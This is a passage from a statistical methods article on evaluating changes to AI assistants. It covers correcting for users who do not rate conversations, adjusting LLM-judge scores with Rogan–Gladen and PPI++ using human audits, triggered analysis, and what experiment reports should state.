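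The design costs little money but makes the estimates much less precise. With the request in the middle column and 5,000 users per invitation, the standard error for silent users' satisfaction is about 3 points for each version and 4 points for the difference between versions.

An intrusive request can also change the outcome. Suppose the interruption makes one in twenty satisfied users dissatisfied. Satisfaction among users who see the request falls by 3.5 points, but the old version's estimate falls by 5 points, from 70% to 65%. Most of this error cancels in the comparison if the request annoys both versions' users equally, but it may not if one version already frustrates its users. Asking once, after the user has finished a task, reduces the risk.

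Providers that have already sent several reminders can sometimes use them to correct for nonresponse, even if the reminders weren't randomised. Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb (2024), in *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup*, extrapolate from early and late respondents to people who never respond. In a student survey with a 16% response rate, they estimated that men were 15 percentage points more likely than women to intend to become entrepreneurs, compared with 20 points among respondents. Selection had raised the men's figure and lowered the women's, so the two biases widened the gap instead of cancelling out. The same could happen when comparing two versions of an assistant.

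Harris and colleagues' method assumes that the unmeasured influences on the answer and on responding are jointly normal, as does the Heckman correction that did poorly at Snap. With more than two reminders, later answers can contradict the model's predictions, but in this survey they did not (p = 0.95). Harris and colleagues warn that opinions may shift between reminders, and that many reminders in quick succession could annoy people into giving answers unrelated to the truth.

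### Scoring a sample of all conversations

Almost every conversation is logged, whether or not the user rates it. A provider can draw users at random from each arm, take one conversation per user and have reviewers score the replies. This gives scores for users who rate and users who don't, so the analysis needs neither response ignorability nor principal ignorability.

Human reviewers are expensive, so many teams use a *judge*, a language model that grades replies. Its mistakes bias the results. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the share of good replies that the judge passes and q<sub>0</sub> the share of bad replies that it fails. If a share θ of replies are good, the judge passes

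$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve this for θ, a correction that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical screening tests in 1978:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}.$$

The provider estimates q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> from an audit, in which people grade some of the replies the judge graded. If q<sub>1</sub> = 90%, q<sub>0</sub> = 70% and the judge passes 72% of replies, then (0.72 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 70% of replies are good. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge tells good replies from bad ones. Here it is 0.6, so a 5-point increase in the share of good replies would raise the judge's pass rate by only 3 points.

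The correction magnifies errors in the audit. *Prediction-powered inference* instead starts from the human grades and uses the judge to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{audit}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{audit}}).$$

If the judge passes 74% of audited replies but 72% of all replies, the audit probably contains slightly too many good ones, so the estimate moves down. A refined version, PPI++, chooses λ to minimise the variance, which makes λ small for a poor judge. To match the silent-user survey's standard error of 2.8 points, with 70% of replies good and unlimited judge scores, each version would need about this many audited replies:

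| Good replies passed / bad replies failed | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, human grades only | 540 | 540 |
| 90% / 70% | 890 | 330 |
| 90% / 90% | 360 | 210 |
| 95% / 95% | 150 | 120 |

With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen needs more human grades than doing without a judge altogether.

Its attraction is that one audit might serve for many models. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the mix of replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether a reply is good. PPI++ can be biased in that situation. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when the error rates also depend on which model wrote the reply. He compared the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge:

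| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared audit | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, an audit for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, an audit for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Sharing an audit made an already wrong answer much worse, and even PPI++ overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and distrusting a shared audit if the two values differ. In a mathematics comparison that passed this check, sharing the audit still produced a false lead of 8.9 points for Qwen.

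A warmer assistant could cause the same problem. Suppose 70% of both versions' replies are good, but the judge passes 50% of the new version's bad replies because of their warmer tone, up from 30% for the old version. The judge's raw score rises from 72% to 78%. Correcting the new score with the old version's audit gives 80%, a false gain of 10 points, while a new audit gives the correct 70%. Audits also need to cover every kind of user. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a way to reduce judges' biases but cautions that it may not protect groups absent from the audited data.

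Scoring the logs replaces the user's satisfaction with someone else's judgement. This can help when users approve of flattery, but a reviewer often can't tell whether the advice worked. A provider that wants to measure satisfaction could use the silent users' survey answers as the audit, correcting the judge's scores towards what users felt. If a user left after the fourth reply, there is still no tenth reply to score.

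### Logging eligibility before the intervention acts

When an intervention can affect only some users at certain moments, the provider can use *triggered analysis*, which logs the moment just before the intervention could act in both arms and compares everyone who reaches it. For a rule that cuts off abusive conversations, the provider would run the abuse classifier in both arms and record each user's first flag, but act on it only in the new arm. The arms are identical up to that flag, so the flagged users are comparable. Because the provider can see who is flagged in each arm, it doesn't need to assume monotonicity or principal ignorability to find the group.

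Suppose the classifier flags 500 of the 10,000 users in each arm, and the cut-off reduces the share of flagged users who return within a week from 55% to 45%. Logins record this outcome for everyone. The estimated effect on flagged users is −10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. Across all users, the effect is −0.5 points. Comparing all users in the two arms would estimate this effect with a standard error of 0.7 points, whereas multiplying the flagged users' effect by 5% gives a standard error of 0.16 points.

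Collecting this data mostly takes engineering work, and errors are common. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) reports that about 10% of LinkedIn's triggered experiments used to be biased. In one, the site showed some members a promotion until they had seen it more than twice or clicked on it. The code logged members only after checking that they had not reached this limit. Only members in the treatment arm could reach it, so the most active ones were missing from that arm's data. Logging every member before the check fixed the problem.

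Another experiment tested a new checkout page while a related experiment hid prices on the page before it. Hiding prices changed who reached the checkout, and the results at checkout differed in direction from those on the earlier page. Comparing two assistants among users who send a third message has the same problem, because the assistants' first two replies affect who sends a third message.

LinkedIn checks whether the number of triggered users in each arm matches the planned split:

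$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_1-E_1)^2}{E_1}+\frac{(n_0-E_0)^2}{E_0},$$

where n<sub>z</sub> is the observed number and E<sub>z</sub> the expected one. If an even split produces 5,200 and 4,800 users, the statistic is 16, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. When the check fails, Chen and colleagues repeat it separately for first-time and returning users. A mismatch only among returning users suggests that the intervention changed how often people came back or whether the code logged them again.

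Sometimes the trigger is observed in only one arm, as when users must accept an offer that the control group never gets. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Zero to Hero*, use the treated users who decline, on whom the intervention should have no effect. They weight the control group by each person's predicted chance of declining. If principal ignorability holds, the weighted average outcome should match the decliners' average. A clear gap between the two means that the assumption or the model has failed. If the gap is no larger than chance would produce, they use it to remove noise from the overall estimate, which reduced the variance by a factor of 60 in one Airbnb experiment. The tutor-training study could have used this check, because everyone who finished a lesson took the test.

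Triggered analysis helps little when a new model writes every reply, because the only safe trigger is the user's first message. It also doesn't recover missing outcomes. If the outcome is a rating, the provider still has to survey users who gave no rating or score their conversations.

### What a report should state

Researchers often don't report missing outcomes. In *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate searched the journal that published the guide. They expected its reporting to be unusually careful, but found that few articles discussed missing outcomes.

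A useful report starts by identifying the people its result describes. Wong and colleagues recommend logging five stages (users targeted, allocated, activated, triggered and treated) and wording the conclusion to match the stage analysed, for example "among users on the latest version who opened the product page". The report should then give engagement in each arm, the assumptions behind the estimate, and the result if those assumptions fail. If a judge supplied the scores, Fiedler would also report the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and whether the models shared an audit.

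For the warmer assistant, with 72% of the surveyed silent users answering, the report might state:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target population | All users assigned to either version, 10,000 per arm |
| Engagement | 3.2% rated the old version and 4.6% the new; 360 of 500 surveyed silent users answered in each arm |
| Estimate | No change in satisfaction (95% interval −6 to +6 points) |
| Assumptions | Silent users who answered the survey represent those who did not, and survey answers match what users would have said at the time |
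| If a tenth of those who did not answer are atypical | −3 to +3 points, before sampling error |
| If nothing is known about those who did not answer | −27 to +27 points, before sampling error |

The last row still allows the 17-point gain in the raw ratings. But that gain could be real only if at least 63% of the people who ignored the survey were atypical, and everyone in that atypical group was satisfied with the new version and dissatisfied with the old.
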